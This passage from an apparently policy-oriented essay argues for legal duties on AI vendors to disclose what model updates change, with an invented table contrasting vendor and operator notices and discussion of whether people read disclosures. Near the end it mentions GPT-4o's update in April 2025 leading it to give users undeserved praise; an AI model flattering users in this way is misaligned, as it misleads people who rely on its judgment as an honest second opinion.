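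Vendors also worry that disclosure would help their rivals. A detailed account of a new training method could, but operators need to know what the model now does, not how the vendor trained it. Competitors can measure much of the model's behavior themselves by paying for some requests. They could still advertise a vendor's admission that its model had become worse at law, and a vendor that disclosed such declines might lose customers to one that did not. Individual promises, such as OpenAI's in May 2025, cannot reduce this disadvantage, but a legal duty on all vendors would.

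The case for secrecy is strongest for safeguards that attackers might probe. Anthropic made this argument for Claude Fable 5's hidden limits before it gave them up. SB 53 offers a sensible compromise for the reports it requires. A developer may remove details to protect trade secrets, cybersecurity, public safety or national security, but it must keep the full version for five years and, as far as those concerns allow, describe what kind of information it removed and why. The same rule for updates would let a vendor announce that it had tightened its biology filters and that some harmless questions might now be blocked, without publishing the filters' rules.

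### A notice that people could use

The operator and the people who use its product need different notices. The vendor does not know that the insurer's staff have stopped checking dates, and the staff have no use for a list of benchmark scores. In this invented example, the operator turns the vendor's notice into advice for the staff after running its own tests:

| | Vendor's notice to the operator | Operator's notice to the staff |
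|---|---|---|
| What changed | A new snapshot behind the same alias from 3 March; filters unchanged | A new summariser from 3 March |
| What got worse | More omissions when summarising long documents | It leaves a date out of about 1 in 20 long letters |
| What got better | Fewer mistakes with figures | It rarely mixes up sums from two policies |
| What remains untested | Scanned documents | Handwritten letters |
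| What to do | Repeat your tests; the old snapshot remains available until 3 June | Check every date in letters longer than two pages |

The row about what got worse matters most, and vendors' release notes most often lack it. Vendors should also report doubts they cannot yet measure, such as the unease of OpenAI's testers in April 2025.

People may not read a disclosure even when vendors provide one. Yannis Bakos, Florencia Marotta-Wurgler and David Trossen tracked visitors to the websites of 90 software companies and found that only one or two in every thousand shoppers opened the licence agreement. People should be more likely to read a short notice about a tool they use at work than a long contract, but most Claude Code users kept the lower reasoning effort that a dialog had announced, whether or not they meant to. Longer explanations are risky too, since the people in Rismani and colleagues'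 experiment who learned more about how their writing assistant worked made more errors.

An operator can protect people who never read the notice. Suppose eight of the insurer's 20 staff read it and four of them start checking dates. Only those four are protected. If instead one person at the operator reads the notice and adds a simple program that highlights any date in a letter that is missing from the summary, all 20 benefit.

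Software could also check some disclosures. If every reply carried a reliable version number, like the one for a vehicle's steering software, the operator's program could repeat its tests whenever the number changed and alert someone if the results got worse. Nobody would have to notice an email, but the tests would detect only the problems the operator had thought to test for.

People who use a chatbot directly have no operator to do this for them. Since they are unlikely to visit a change log, the vendor could show them a short message when they next ask for the kind of help that has changed. If there were too many messages, people would learn to close them unread, so the vendor would have to save them for changes that affect what users should check or trust.

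Users who read and understand an update notice may still be worse off than before the update. With a clear warning in April 2025, ChatGPT users would have known to ignore GPT-4o's praise, but they would still have lost a useful second opinion. To get one back, they would have needed access to the old model or a better one.
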